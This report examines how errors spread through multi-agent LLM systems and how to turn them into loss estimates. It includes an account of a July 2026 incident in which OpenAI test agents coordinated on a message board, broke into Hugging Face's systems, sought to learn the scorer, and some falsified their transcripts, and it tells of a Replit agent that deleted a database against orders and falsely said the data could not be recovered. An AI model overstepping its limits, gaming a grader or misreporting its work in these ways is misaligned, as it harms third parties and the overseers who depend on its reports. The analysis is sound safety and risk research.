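Yu and colleagues have a group of agents answer a question twice. The second run differs only in an injected error, such as a changed date or name. An AI judge then compares each agent's input and output across the two runs. It scores the difference from 0 to 1 on each of four error types: factual errors, hallucinations (unsupported or invented content), unfaithfulness to the source material, and irrelevance to the task.

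These scores measure how much the content changed, which can differ from how wrong it became. Suppose the correct answer is 1905, the agents normally answer 1912, and after the injection they answer 1921. Both answers are wrong, perhaps equally so, but the difference between them is above zero. A change can even be a correction, because the normal run may contain mistakes. The judge grades severity separately to distinguish these cases, but the coefficients come from the size of the change.

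For each agent, REPA fits two equations:

x_in = A f

x_out = M x_in

Here f lists the changes in everything that reaches the agent, including messages from other agents. The matrix A gives the resulting change in the agent's input, x_in, and M gives the change in its output, x_out. Each row and column of M stands for one error type, so an entry can represent, for example, a tendency for factual errors in the input to become hallucinations in the output. Yu and colleagues estimate both matrices by regression on questions they don't use for testing, and they allow no negative entries.

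With only one error type, each agent's two matrices reduce to a single number. Suppose a research agent passes on 0.6 of any change in its sources, and a writing agent passes on 0.5 of any change in the research notes. The final text then contains 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 of the original change. If the change can also reach the final text by a second route that passes on 0.2, REPA adds the two amounts and predicts 0.5. REPA treats each round of a feedback loop as a separate step, so the number of routes is always finite.

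In this calculation, the coefficients for the routes can add up to more than one. For example, if an agent sends a wrong price to five others with a coefficient of 0.6 each, the coefficients add up to 3. REPA can therefore represent non-conserved losses, which the Eisenberg–Noe model cannot.

Adding the effects of each route works less well when agents vote. If one of three voting agents has the wrong answer, the majority is still right, but if two have the same wrong answer, the result is wrong. A model that gives each voter a coefficient of one third predicts changes in the result of 0.33 and 0.67, when the true changes are 0 and 1. Yu and colleagues say their equations do not imply that text generation is linear, and one of the workflows they tested uses voting.

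### Good rankings and rough magnitudes

Most of the tests used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. Yu and colleagues organised the agents in six ways: a chain, parallel agents that vote, a debate, a hierarchy, a feedback loop and a mesh. They repeated the tests with three open models from the Qwen family. For each test question they measured only the injected error, then used the fitted matrices to predict how much the final answer would change.

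They compared REPA with simpler methods that relate the injected error to the final answer and ignore the steps in between. The ranges below cover the three models.

| Method | Rank correlation | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| One number for the whole workflow | 0.04–0.27 | 0.27–0.29 |
| Direct regression with a full matrix | 0.36–0.58 | 0.25–0.26 |
| REPA | 0.83–0.85 | 0.22–0.24 |

The rank correlation compares the predicted and actual order of the test conditions, from least to most affected, and equals 1 if the two orders match exactly. One condition, for example, is a debate in which one agent is given a factual error. The mean absolute error is the average gap between the predicted and actual change. REPA was far better than direct regression at ordering the conditions, but only slightly better at predicting the size of the change.

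An average error of 0.23 is large on a scale from 0 to 1. If REPA predicts 0.3, as in the two-step example, an error of that size would put the actual change at about 0.07 or 0.53. A company could still use such predictions to choose the less fragile of two workflows, but not to decide how much money to set aside.

The rank correlation uses totals over many questions, where random misses partly cancel, while the absolute error compares individual answers. Neither measure directly shows whether predictions were too high or too low on average, which matters most for forecasting total losses.

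REPA's lead in the rankings may be partly due to an easier task. The direct regression fitted a single matrix to all the places where an error could enter a workflow, whereas REPA used information about whether the error had gone to one agent or to all of them, which has a large effect on the outcome. A separate regression for each entry point would have been a stronger baseline.

Yu and colleagues then extended the tests to ten subject areas, including HotpotQA. The average rank correlation was 0.81 and the average absolute error was 0.29, but the errors ranged from 0.02 to 0.49. REPA ranked the conditions well on questions about both DNA (0.93) and photosynthesis (0.82), but its average error was 0.02 on DNA and 0.39 on photosynthesis. A user who saw only the rankings would have had little reason to expect such a large difference in error.

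Rankings are enough for some purposes, such as choosing which agent to repair. In another experiment, the researchers disabled some of the agents and allowed each repair method to restore one. When a separately fitted version of REPA chose the agent, accuracy rose from about 17% to 31%, compared with 32% when no agents were disabled. This method needed a healthy run of the same question for comparison. A company could make such runs in testing, but it would not usually have one for a new customer request.

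### One misled agent or all of them

Yu and colleagues also counted correct final answers, so failure can be clearly defined as a wrong final answer. When they gave a factual error to a single agent, average accuracy across the six workflows fell by about 2 to 4 percentage points, depending on the model. When they gave the same error to every agent that used the shared input, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 points.

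In the first test, the agents could probably compare the error with correct material that other agents still had, but in the second they had nothing to compare it with. Nagaraj and Lee's simulation assumed a fault that affects many agents at once, and this experiment shows the effect of a comparable fault. However, the fault was in the shared source material, and a defect in a shared model might have a different effect.

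The loss in accuracy varied widely between workflows. When all agents received the error, the 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 38% to 8% in the mesh, but only from 34% to 28% in the feedback loop. The largest model was the most accurate without an injected error, but it still lost 21 to 33 percentage points across the six workflows.

Most of the damage in the second test occurred without agents passing the error to one another, so an analyst who measured only the transmission coefficients between agents would miss it. REPA can cover both cases because it includes the shared input as a separate route to each agent, provided the analyst knows which sources the agents share.

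### An AI judge as the measuring instrument

The bank models use audited accounts, but REPA's scores come from an AI model's reading of two texts, so Yu and colleagues tested how reliable such readings are. They had GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 each grade 200 pairs of outputs with two different prompts, and used the average as a reference. They compared cheaper models with that reference and chose DeepSeek-v4-Pro as their main judge.

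Lin's concordance coefficient measured agreement between judges. It is 1 only if two judges give identical scores, and it falls if they disagree about which cases are worse or if one is consistently harsher. The chosen judge's coefficient was 0.87 for factual errors and 0.60 for hallucinations. The two reference models agreed with each other at 0.93 and 0.75, so even the better judges differed noticeably about hallucinations. All the judges were AI models, and a mistake they shared would not lower any of these figures.

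Yu and colleagues state that this audit does not validate the scores behind the earlier propagation results, because the scoring procedures differed. In the audit, the judge graded each output separately from 0 to 4, and the researchers subtracted one grade from the other. In the propagation tests, the judge saw both texts together and estimated the difference directly. The judge's prompt in those tests also named the intended injection and included an instruction not to treat that information as evidence.

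A judge that knows which error to look for may overstate it. If it exaggerates both the injected error and the change in the final answer, the predictions will appear to match the outcomes better than they do. Random noise in the scores for an agent's input instead pulls the fitted coefficients towards zero, and this bias grows as coefficients are multiplied along a chain. If three coefficients are each 10% too low, their product is about 27% too low.

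These problems cast less doubt on the accuracy results. An AI judge also checked the final answers, but it compared each one with a known correct answer, which is much easier than scoring a difference between two texts.

### Correction and recovery

Agents can also remove errors. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) studied chains in which each agent received the question and all earlier answers, then wrote its own answer. They split the answers into individual claims and scored how poorly each claim was supported. Their amplification factor is the final answer's score divided by the first answer's score, so a value below one means errors shrank along the chain.

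Across 250 chains of two agents, the score fell from 0.413 to 0.345, or 84% of its starting value. Across 250 chains of three, it fell from 0.422 to 0.272, or 64%. The researchers also define a recovery rate, the share of hallucinated claims that later agents correct. The table shows what happened to claims between one agent and the next.

| Outcome for the claim | First to second agent | Second to third agent |
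|---|---|---|
| Corrected | 31.8% | 38.6% |
| Hallucination kept | 24.7% | 17.9% |
| Hallucination weakened | 18.5% | 20.4% |
| Hallucination made worse | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| Deleted | 10.6% | 12.1% |
| True claim damaged or removed | 3.4% | 4.1% |
| Changed in meaning | 2.1% | 1.3% |

Some of the improvement came from deleting false claims, which lowers the hallucination score without supplying the right information. Some revisions also damaged claims that had been true. In the three-agent chains, the hallucination score fell by about a third, but factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. Whether the chains reduced errors therefore depends on which score one uses.

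The amplification factor cannot replace a transmission coefficient because it does not separate inherited errors from new ones. Suppose the first answer scores 0.42 and the second 0.34. The factor is the same whether the second agent repeated 80% of the first agent's errors and added none, or ignored the first answer and made errors of its own. Jamshidi and colleagues give an equation that separates the two kinds of error, but they leave estimating its coefficients to future work. REPA avoids the ambiguity by subtracting a run without the injected error.

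The averages in the paper imply that GPT-5.3 always went first in the main experiment, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third. The final score may therefore be low because LLaMA makes fewer unsupported claims, whatever it receives. In a separate test of all six orders, the final scores were 0.326 and 0.338 when GPT-5.3 went last, compared with an average of 0.418 when it went first. Seeing earlier answers therefore seems to have lowered the score, but by about 0.09 rather than the 0.15 in the main result.

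The hallucination score has no true zero either. Part of it is a penalty for resembling known types of hallucination, and a claim that resembles none of them still gets half the maximum penalty, which distorts any ratio of two scores. If a perfect answer scored 0.2, for example, the excess over 0.2 would have fallen from 0.22 to 0.07 in the three-agent chains, a ratio of about 0.3 instead of 0.64.

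Error correction also seems to depend on whether agents are asked to do it. In Jamshidi and colleagues' chains, every agent after the first was asked to improve an answer. *MASIF* (2026) examined how groups of agents absorb errors made at intermediate steps. The agent that made the error corrected it in 20.3% of cases and worked around it in another 14.3%. A coordinating agent intervened in 9.8%, but an ordinary downstream agent repaired the error in only 1.4%. The low rate of downstream repair is consistent with Reid and colleagues' view that agents typically accept flawed input without question.

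In banking, "recovery" means that creditors get money back after a default. An agent that corrects a claim stops the error from spreading further, but the correction does not return money if another agent has already paid an invoice based on that claim. The transmission coefficient should therefore account for corrections made before any agent acts, and the recovery rate for actions that are later reversed.

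If a coefficient of 0.6 comes from the outputs that agents produced, it already reflects the cases in which they noticed the error. An analyst who then reduced the loss by a further 35%, because agents correct about 35% of claims, would be counting the same corrections twice.

In *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) model three kinds of correction. An agent can check a claim before it receives a false version, reject the false version when it arrives, or correct itself after it has started to repeat it. The first two make the agent less likely to spread the false version at all, and the third shortens the time it spends spreading it.

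### Whether coefficients carry over

A transmission coefficient describes behaviour, so it can change with the model, the task or the wording of a prompt, whereas a debt stays the same when the borrower changes its software. A company would therefore want to know whether it could measure the coefficients once and keep using them.

REPA produced similar results on three models, but Yu and colleagues fitted new matrices for each model and workflow. The results therefore support the method but don't show that any particular coefficient can be reused for another model or workflow. A direct test would fit the matrices on one model and use them to predict errors in another. All three models also came from the same family, and the researchers leave mixed groups of models, tool use and workflows that change during a task to future work.

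The study tested how many measurements an estimate needs. The uncertainty with 100 measurements was about a fifth of the uncertainty with five, and the study chose 100 as a practical default. Sampling theory predicts a similar reduction, since uncertainty usually shrinks with the square root of the sample size. More measurements make a coefficient more precise for the system under test, but they do not make that coefficient valid after a model update.

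Niu and colleagues connected six copies of grok-4.3 in three networks, in which each agent had two, four or five neighbours, and had one agent send a false report. They measured a coefficient, the average number of neighbours that accepted the report, of 0.67, 1.33 and 1.67 respectively. Exactly one third of the agents that received the report accepted it in every network, so the coefficient varied only with the number of neighbours the experiment's design gave each agent.

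These figures match Nagaraj and Lee's branching ratio, which is the number of agents within reach multiplied by the chance of spreading to each. But Niu and colleagues had in effect chosen the one third themselves. They gave each agent a reliability figure for its own information and told it that the neighbour's report was 80% reliable. Two of the six agents had figures below 80%, and one had exactly 80%. In all 420 decisions, the model followed the source with the higher figure, or answered that it was unsure when the two were equal. The researchers therefore describe the experiment as a test of instruction-following, not an estimate of how readily agents believe false claims.

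The result also shows that the branching ratio can overstate how far an error will spread. A ratio of 1.67 is well above the threshold at which an outbreak can take over a large network. In the full runs on the most connected network, however, the false report stopped after one round, when it had reached a third of the other agents. The rest had information at least as reliable as the report, so they either rejected it or remained unsure. A coefficient of one third can mean that every agent accepts a third of false reports, or that a third of agents accept all of them, and the error spreads much further in the first case.

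Niu and colleagues prove that adding links between agents leaves the initial growth rate of spread unchanged if each agent divides a fixed amount of communication among its neighbours and all agents are equally susceptible. Calculating spread from a workflow diagram therefore requires some information about how much the agents send along each link.

Liu (2026), in *Contagion Networks*, warns against measuring transmission without a suitable control. In the paper's experiment, one agent repeatedly chose the better of another agent's two answers, and that other agent shifted towards the reasoning strategy behind the chosen answer. The coefficient is the size of this shift, so it measures the spread of preferences rather than errors.

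Liu then replaced the evaluating agents with coin flips. In one comparison, real evaluators produced an average coefficient of 0.20 and coin flips 0.13. In another, real evaluators produced 0.15 and coin flips 0.17. Neither difference was statistically significant. The formula counts a shift in any direction as a positive amount, so it gives a positive contagion coefficient even when there is nothing to pass on.

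A similar problem could affect REPA, because two runs of an agent can differ even when nobody injects an error. Yu and colleagues reduced the risk by setting the models' temperature to zero, which removes most of the deliberate randomness from their output. Companies often run agents with some randomness, so they would need to compare pairs of runs without injected errors to measure how much difference to expect by chance.

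Liu's results also suggest how unstable such coefficients can be. The coefficient from GPT-4o to DeepSeek was about 0.13 in the newer experiment, but between 0.85 and 1.3 in Liu's earlier study, which involved both text and images. In the newer experiment, removing the instructions that gave each agent a preferred style raised the average coefficient from 0.15 to 0.25, though only in a single run. Some of this variation is probably noise, but a coefficient that changes this much between studies is of little use for calculating losses.

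A broader comparison could separate the effect of the model from that of the workflow. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) has a suitable design. It tests 260 configurations across five ways of organising agents, six benchmarks and three model families, and keeps tools, prompts and computing resources the same. It measures task performance, but researchers could inject errors into the same configurations and compare the coefficients.

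### From an error score to a loss

Yu and colleagues state that their scores measure responses to injected errors and are not probabilities of failure. An average score of 0.3 could mean that three answers in ten changed completely, or that every answer changed a little. If the answers are payment instructions, complete changes to three in ten could mean three wrong payments, while small changes to all ten might cause none, for example if only the wording changed.

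The fall in accuracy is more useful for estimating losses because it is a difference between two failure rates. Even so, the calculation needs several other figures. Suppose that 1% of purchase orders start from a wrong price in a shared file, and that the error adds 20 percentage points to the chance that the agents place a wrong order. If staff catch half of the wrong orders in time and each of the others costs $2,000, the expected loss is

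0.01 × 0.20 × 0.5 × $2,000 = $2 per order

The experiments measured only the second number, using quiz questions. They cannot supply the first because the researchers injected every error themselves. The other two depend on the company's staff and contracts. As with Nagaraj and Lee's formula, multiplying averages underestimates the loss if staff miss the same errors that agents miss.

*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) estimates failure probabilities directly. It combines test evidence on each agent with an explicit description of how the agents' failures lead to a system failure, and produces a range instead of a single figure. In its example, three copies of an agent that identifies hazards vote on the answer. The range based on the separate copies was of the same order of magnitude as the range based on the vote results. Voting protected the system against its worst copy, but was not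 clearly better than relying on the best one.

Another approach is to count harmful actions instead of scoring text. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) compared single agents with groups of agents on customer-service tasks and counted wrongful changes to a database. These changes are much closer to a realized loss, since a wrongly cancelled booking affects a customer whatever the agents said to each other. Overall, the study detected no difference in wrongful changes between single agents and groups.

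The group appeared to help in one case. On airline tasks with the small model GPT-5-nano, wrongful changes fell from 28 with the single agent to 14 with the group, but failures through inaction or exhaustion rose by 35. The study counts this case as a tie. Which of the two did less damage depends on how harmful each kind of failure is relative to the others. An airline that knew this could choose between the group and the single agent without estimating the cost of any failure in money.

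## What investigators counted after the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

Researchers who inject an error know where it started, but investigators of a real incident have to work this out from the surviving records. In July 2026, during an OpenAI test of how well its models could hack, agents that should have worked alone began exchanging messages and got onto the internet. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

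Two detailed accounts appeared on August 26. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, analysed the agents' messages and transcripts for the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. The other account was OpenAI's own technical report.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 used an improvised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. These figures may not fit directly into a contagion model that treats joining the attack as a default, messages as the exposure and 700 out of 1,200 as the transmission rate.

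### Joining as a failure event

The failure event here is joining the attack. Wijk and colleagues counted an agent as having joined if it attacked Hugging Face's systems or did something clearly in aid of the attack, such as looking online for leaked Hugging Face credentials. Under this rule, an agent that looked for a password and gave up counts the same as one that took over a server. The figure of 700 is an estimate, because they used an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to search the transcripts for these agents, and the model makes mistakes. In a separate search for agents that had falsified parts of their own transcripts, it found 96 but missed several others that the investigators knew about.

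Another analyst could reasonably define failure differently. If an agent fails when it first posts on a message board it should not be using, about 1,200 agents failed, most of them before the attack began. If it fails only when it runs commands on Hugging Face's machines, probably far fewer than 700 did.

Whichever condition the analyst chooses, the number of failures is a poor guide to the damage because the agents contributed very unequally. A defaulting bank, by contrast, owes a known amount. One agent found the first working credentials and later the first way to extract data from a Hugging Face server, and OpenAI attributes the main chain of break-ins to a single agent. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 separate actions from its own logs, an average of 25 for each of the 700 agents, but the average doesn't show these differences.

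### What a count of messages measures

The number of messages doesn't limit how much anyone can lose, so it cannot serve as a measure of exposure. The number also depends on what counts as a message. The board held about 1.2 million entries because agents split each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces. Wijk and colleagues put the pieces back together and counted about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files. A second method, based on the transcripts, gave about 110,000 messages, which they consider too high, probably because it included messages that agents tried and failed to post.

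A single message could matter more than thousands of others. On July 10, an agent posted Hugging Face credentials it had found online, and every agent that read the post could use them. Wijk and colleagues write that the agent had found two working credentials, whereas OpenAI counts 14. To calculate the blast radius, an analyst would need to know what each credential unlocked and which agents had read the post, neither of which can be determined from the total number of messages.

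Some messages prevented harm. One agent found someone's email credentials and considered using them to ask a researcher for access to a private dataset, but first asked the board for consent. Another agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the first agent apparently dropped the plan.

Wijk and colleagues also used an AI analysis to score, from 1 to 5, how much an agent changed what it did in response to a message. They squared the scores, so one reaction scored 5 counted as much as 25 scored 1. By this measure, a small share of the messages accounted for much of the influence.

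These scores are closer to a transmission coefficient than a raw count is, because they measure what happened at the receiving agent. But like the REPA scores in the laboratory experiments, they measure change rather than harm, so the objection to the email could score highly for stopping something harmful. Squaring the scores also makes the influence look more concentrated than adding them would.

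### Influence or a common cause

The 700 agents that joined the attack were 58% of the 1,200, but the 1,200 include agents that had stopped running before it began. Wijk and colleagues also looked at the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack started, and found that more than 90% of them joined. The 700 were at most 3.5% of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched.

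None of these percentages is a transmission rate, which would count only the agents that joined because of other agents. Some might have attacked Hugging Face anyway, since about 95% of those involved ran on the same research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. OpenAI later found that attempts to probe systems outside the assigned task had become more common during one of the training runs behind this model.

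The agents on the board also tended to be stuck on tasks that no model has ever solved. The test has 198 such tasks out of 898, and some of them are probably impossible. These 198 tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. On average, agents discussed each of them about 47 times as often as each of the other tasks. Being stuck seems to have led agents to the board, so its users were probably more inclined to cheat than the average agent even before they read any messages.

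Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the expected answers to their tasks. Many thought these answers were useless because they shared a mistaken belief that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained in the wrong way. They had taken this idea from the published paper describing the test, but OpenAI ran no such check. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked.

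This resembles the laboratory test in which every agent received the same wrong fact, but here the belief also spread by message. The agent that started the board passed the belief to a newcomer that had the same task and could have read the paper for itself. Investigators cannot tell from a shared false belief alone whether one agent got it from the other.

The timing is better evidence of influence. Early on July 11, about 20% of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack. One agent then found a way to extract data from Hugging Face, another posted a working copy of the method, and participation rose above 90%. The model and the tasks had not changed that morning, so they cannot explain the rise. But the post may only have given a method to agents that were already prepared to attack Hugging Face, and they would have joined at the same moment as agents that the post persuaded.

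Wijk and colleagues used an AI analysis to list the reasons that 100 agents gave in their reasoning when they joined during the busiest hour. An agent could give several reasons.

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
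| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software the agent had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Taken at face value, most agents' reasons were connected with their own tasks, and only a quarter of agents were following an assignment or a division of labour. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications in detail. Agents can also be wrong about causes. For example, the agent that started the message board saw others posting there and concluded that many had discovered messaging at the same time, but it had given them the idea.

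In a smaller case, the records were detailed enough to distinguish copying from independent invention. On July 9, an agent created a personal mailbox on the board, and no other agent used it. About five hours later, a second agent created one. In its reasoning, it described mailboxes as a new convention, so it had probably not copied the first agent. Later, another agent inspected an existing mailbox and decided to adopt the convention. A graph of the number of mailboxes would not distinguish the second agent's invention from the later agent's copying.

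An investigator would need to know when each agent read about the attack and when it first took part. Wijk and colleagues reconstructed many of these times. In a test against known times, their median error was 12 seconds, although the largest was about nine hours. Accurate times can rule out influence if an agent acted before it read anything about the attack, but they cannot show whether an agent that read about it first would have acted anyway.

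Measuring the board's effect on whether agents joined the attack requires a comparison with agents that had the same model, similar tasks and similar computing budgets but never found the board. Such agents may well exist among the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched, but most of the transcripts it gave the investigators came from a search for agents that had used the board. For example, if 90% of the agents on the board joined the attack and 60% of comparable agents elsewhere tried to attack Hugging Face on their own, the board would account for 30 percentage points. If only 2% of the comparable agents tried, it would account for 88 points. The comparison should count attempts rather than successes, because agents without the board also lacked the credentials posted there.

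A controlled experiment would be even more convincing. Researchers could rerun the test in a secure copy of the environment and let only randomly chosen agents see the board, much as they inject errors in the laboratory. This would be the most direct test, but Wijk and colleagues could not query the research model because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access. That was a sensible precaution after the model attacked another company.

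In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to break into systems outside its assigned task could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software from OpenAI's commercial products. Changing the setup that all the agents share can therefore greatly change their behaviour, even if the messages between them stay the same.

The Decoder reports that METR's questions for investigations of this kind include whether different instances of a model colluded and whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. In this case, the outside investigators examined the collaboration, but training was beyond their scope, so the only evidence about training comes from OpenAI.

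At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same time, including the most important coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably shut them down. An analyst who saw only the stopping times might instead conclude that one agent's failure had brought down the others.

### Losses without prices

Reuters wrote in August that the AI incidents disclosed around that time had caused no reported damage. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's later account, unless "damage" means only losses that have been given a monetary value.

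| Loss | What OpenAI recorded | What a cost estimate would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Control of Hugging Face's systems | Agents' commands ran on 41 production workers, the processes that handle datasets | Staff time and the cost of repairs |
| Private code | Agents downloaded four repositories | How useful the code would be to an attacker or competitor |
| Private data | Agents copied files including archives of 16 MB and 731 MB | Whose data it was and what harm the leak caused |
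| Credentials | Agents obtained keys to cloud, messaging and other services | The work of replacing them and checking for misuse |
| OpenAI's research systems | Staff removed 22 administrator accounts and began rebuilding a cluster, a database and storage | Staff time and the cost of the rebuild |
| Halted work | OpenAI stopped the test, and later all training and use of the research model | The value of the delayed research |

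OpenAI describes a company-wide response but gives no hours or costs. It found no effect on its customers' data or its products. Wijk and colleagues put the cost of AI model access for their investigation at about $400,000, which OpenAI provided free. That figure is part of the cost of investigating and doesn't measure the harm to Hugging Face. The extent of the break-in was outside the scope of their investigation.

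The items in the table are also difficult to add up. Agents downloaded the 731 MB file twice, first to a hijacked server and later to OpenAI's own environment. Treating each download as a separate loss would count the same data twice. OpenAI treats the agents' attack on its own systems as separate from the attack on Hugging Face, but its response dealt with both, so anyone calculating the clean-up cost of the Hugging Face attack would need a rule for dividing that work.

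### What came back

Hugging Face shut the agents out on July 13 and had replaced at least some of the stolen credentials by the time OpenAI contacted it on July 20. Replacing credentials prevents further use of the old ones, but it does not make copied files secret again. The recovery rate could therefore be close to one for control of the servers and zero for the secrecy of the code, and averaging the two would misrepresent both.

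Recovery might have been much harder if the agents had deleted what they found. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". According to Wijk and colleagues, one agent obtained a key that could delete or restart Hugging Face's machines and decided against using it that way. The blast radius still includes the damage the agent could have done with that key.

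The software investor Jason Lemkin reported that in July 2025 an AI coding agent from Replit deleted the production database of an application he was building with it, although he had told it to make no changes. The database held records on more than a thousand executives and companies. The agent then told him that a rollback could not restore the data, but he tried one and it worked.

The recovery rate for those records was close to one, although the agent had said that none could be recovered. He still lost the time he had spent on the problem. An agent that has just made a serious mistake is a poor source on whether anyone can undo it. A company can measure the recovery rate for deleted data much more reliably by restoring a backup in a drill.

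## Service outages and the cost of halted work

OpenAI's losses after the Hugging Face attack included halted research, which OpenAI did not price. Halted work is usually easier to price than leaked code because a company can count the tasks it expected to finish during an outage and find out what happened to each.

### From stopped tasks to a loss

The basic calculation is

Loss = v × (N × s − R − C)

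N is the number of tasks due during the outage, and s is the share of those tasks that depends on the stopped service. R is the number of tasks the company reroutes to another service or to its own staff, C is the number it completes later, and v is the value of one task.

Suppose an agent system is due to handle 400 tasks an hour and stops for three hours. All the tasks depend on it, so s is 1 and 1,200 tasks stop. The company does 60% of them later (720) and reroutes 20% (240), which leaves 240 that are never done. At $5 a task, the loss is $1,200. If the tasks are all alike, only this last step requires a dollar value.

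In the bank models' terms, the exposure is 1,200 tasks, or $6,000, and the failure event is the stoppage. The recovery rate is the share of tasks recovered by catching up or rerouting, here 80%. A creditor recovers money from what the borrower has left, but this company's recovery depends mostly on its own spare capacity. If its agents can handle 500 tasks an hour and 400 new ones keep arriving, they can work through only 100 delayed tasks an hour, so clearing the backlog of 720 takes more than seven hours. A company whose agents already run at full capacity would never catch up. Two customers of the same provider can therefore have very different recovery rates in the same outage.

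Late work can also cost money if staff need overtime or the company owes a penalty for missing a deadline. A backup service may charge more for rerouted work. The table adds invented costs of these kinds to the example.

| What happens to the tasks | Number | Cost per task | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody does them | 240 | $5.00 | $1,200 |
| The company does them later | 720 | $1.00 | $720 |
| The company reroutes them | 240 | $0.50 | $120 |
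| **Total** | **1,200** | | **$2,040** |

The recovery rate is now 66%. For some tasks, a delay is as bad as a cancellation. A fraud check that finishes after the payment has gone out is useless, so it belongs in the first row.

An outage can stop work for much longer than the outage itself lasts. When Anthropic's Claude models had problems on August 24, 2026, a user quoted in Outlook Business' *Claude Down! Users Report Outage Across Chat, Code And API* warned that people with looped tasks or agent workflows would find their work undone in the morning. If an agent starts an eight-hour job at midnight, a ten-minute outage stops it at 1 a.m., and nobody restarts it until 8 a.m., the company loses seven hours of work. N should therefore count the tasks due from the start of the outage until work resumes, which may be long after the provider has fixed the fault.

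### The CrowdStrike outage

On July 19, 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed Windows computers around the world. Airlines, hospitals and banks all relied on the software, so their systems failed on the same day.

Parametrix's *CrowdStrike’s Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) puts the direct loss from the CrowdStrike outage at $5.4 billion for Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft. Parametrix found that the outage disrupted 124 of these 499 companies. It monitors cloud services and sells insurance against their outages, so it has good data but also a commercial interest in the subject.

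The CrowdStrike outage cost the 124 Fortune 500 companies it disrupted an average of $44 million each. Average losses by industry ranged from $6 million in manufacturing to $143 million for airlines. Claims Journal's *Fortune 500’s Insured Losses for CrowdStrike Could Reach $1 Billion* (2024) gives $44 million as the average per Fortune 500 company, but the total loss of $5.4 billion divided among 499 companies is only about $11 million each.

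Parametrix defines direct losses as lost revenue and increased expenses, according to the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption*. Parametrix's report gives the annual revenue of the affected companies in each industry, but not the formula that turns revenue into a loss or the amount of work the companies made up later. Work made up later could matter a great deal for airlines, since a passenger whose Friday flight is cancelled may travel on Sunday with the same ticket. If the model counts that fare as lost, the estimate is too high. But Parametrix left out losses at businesses that rely on the affected companies, which makes its figure too low as a total for the economy.

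The monitoring data are more transparent. On a normal workday, about 300 of the roughly 6,000 technology companies that Parametrix follows report an interruption, and 18% of those call it critical. On the day of the outage, 700 reported one, and 39% of those called it critical. The number of critical reports rose from about 54 to about 273. Some services would have failed that day anyway, so it is important to subtract the normal level. Microsoft's Azure cloud had a separate outage the day before, so a few of the 700 may still have been dealing with that.

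Parametrix expected insurers to cover only 10% to 20% of the loss, or $540 million to $1.08 billion. It took this ratio from past studies, not from the companies' policies. Large companies usually bear the first part of a loss themselves and buy cover with limits well below what an outage can cost. For example, a company that loses $44 million and has a policy covering losses between $10 million and $18 million collects $8 million, or 18% of its loss.

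The analytics firm CyberCube estimated insured losses of $400 million to $1.5 billion, according to CIO Dive. This range overlaps with Parametrix's, but CyberCube's covers the whole cyber insurance market and Parametrix's covers only the Fortune 500. The reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter also expected most of the damage to be uninsured, according to Gorelick (2024) in Fortune. An insurance payment moves part of a loss to the insurer without changing the total, so adding the insured loss to the $5.4 billion would count it twice.

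The CrowdStrike figures also should not be reused for a different service, because the share s depends on both the company and the service and has to be measured for each pair. Healthcare companies had the largest losses in this outage, but Parametrix finds them less exposed to outages at the big cloud providers.

### Two estimates for the AWS outage

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing power and storage. On October 20, 2025, a failure in one of its US regions disrupted services including Snapchat, Coinbase and Venmo. Parametrix estimated that US companies lost $500 million to $650 million (Insurance Edge, *Parametrix Estimates AWS Outage Costs*, 2025). CyberCube (2025) gave a range of $38 million to $581 million, and Insurance Journal's *CyberCube* (2025) puts the likely figure at about $40 million.

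These estimates could both be right, because Parametrix estimated the total financial loss of US companies and CyberCube estimated what insurers would pay worldwide. For example, US companies could have lost $600 million while insurers paid $40 million. The top of CyberCube's range is harder to reconcile with Parametrix's figure, because insurers would then be paying about as much as all US companies lost. That is plausible only if losses abroad were very large or Parametrix's estimate is much too low. CyberCube expected most outcomes to fall near the bottom of its range and set the top high to leave a margin.

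Artemis' *Amazon AWS outage not a catastrophe for parametric cyber* (2025) mentions a possible cost of billions for technology and internet services around the world. That figure covers more countries than Parametrix's and more kinds of loss, since it includes lost opportunity as well as downtime.

The length of the outage depends on how it is defined. Parametrix identified a severe phase of 2 hours 36 minutes, which affected most customers in the region, and a patchier phase of 7.5 hours. Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *JLR Cyberattack* describes a 15-hour outage. At the same hourly loss, the estimate for 15 hours is almost six times the estimate for the severe phase alone.

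The cost also varied by hour. The severe phase fell during the night in the US, which limited the impact there, according to Zywave (2025). The formula's N is small at night for a business whose customers are asleep, but it may be as high as during the day for agents that run overnight.

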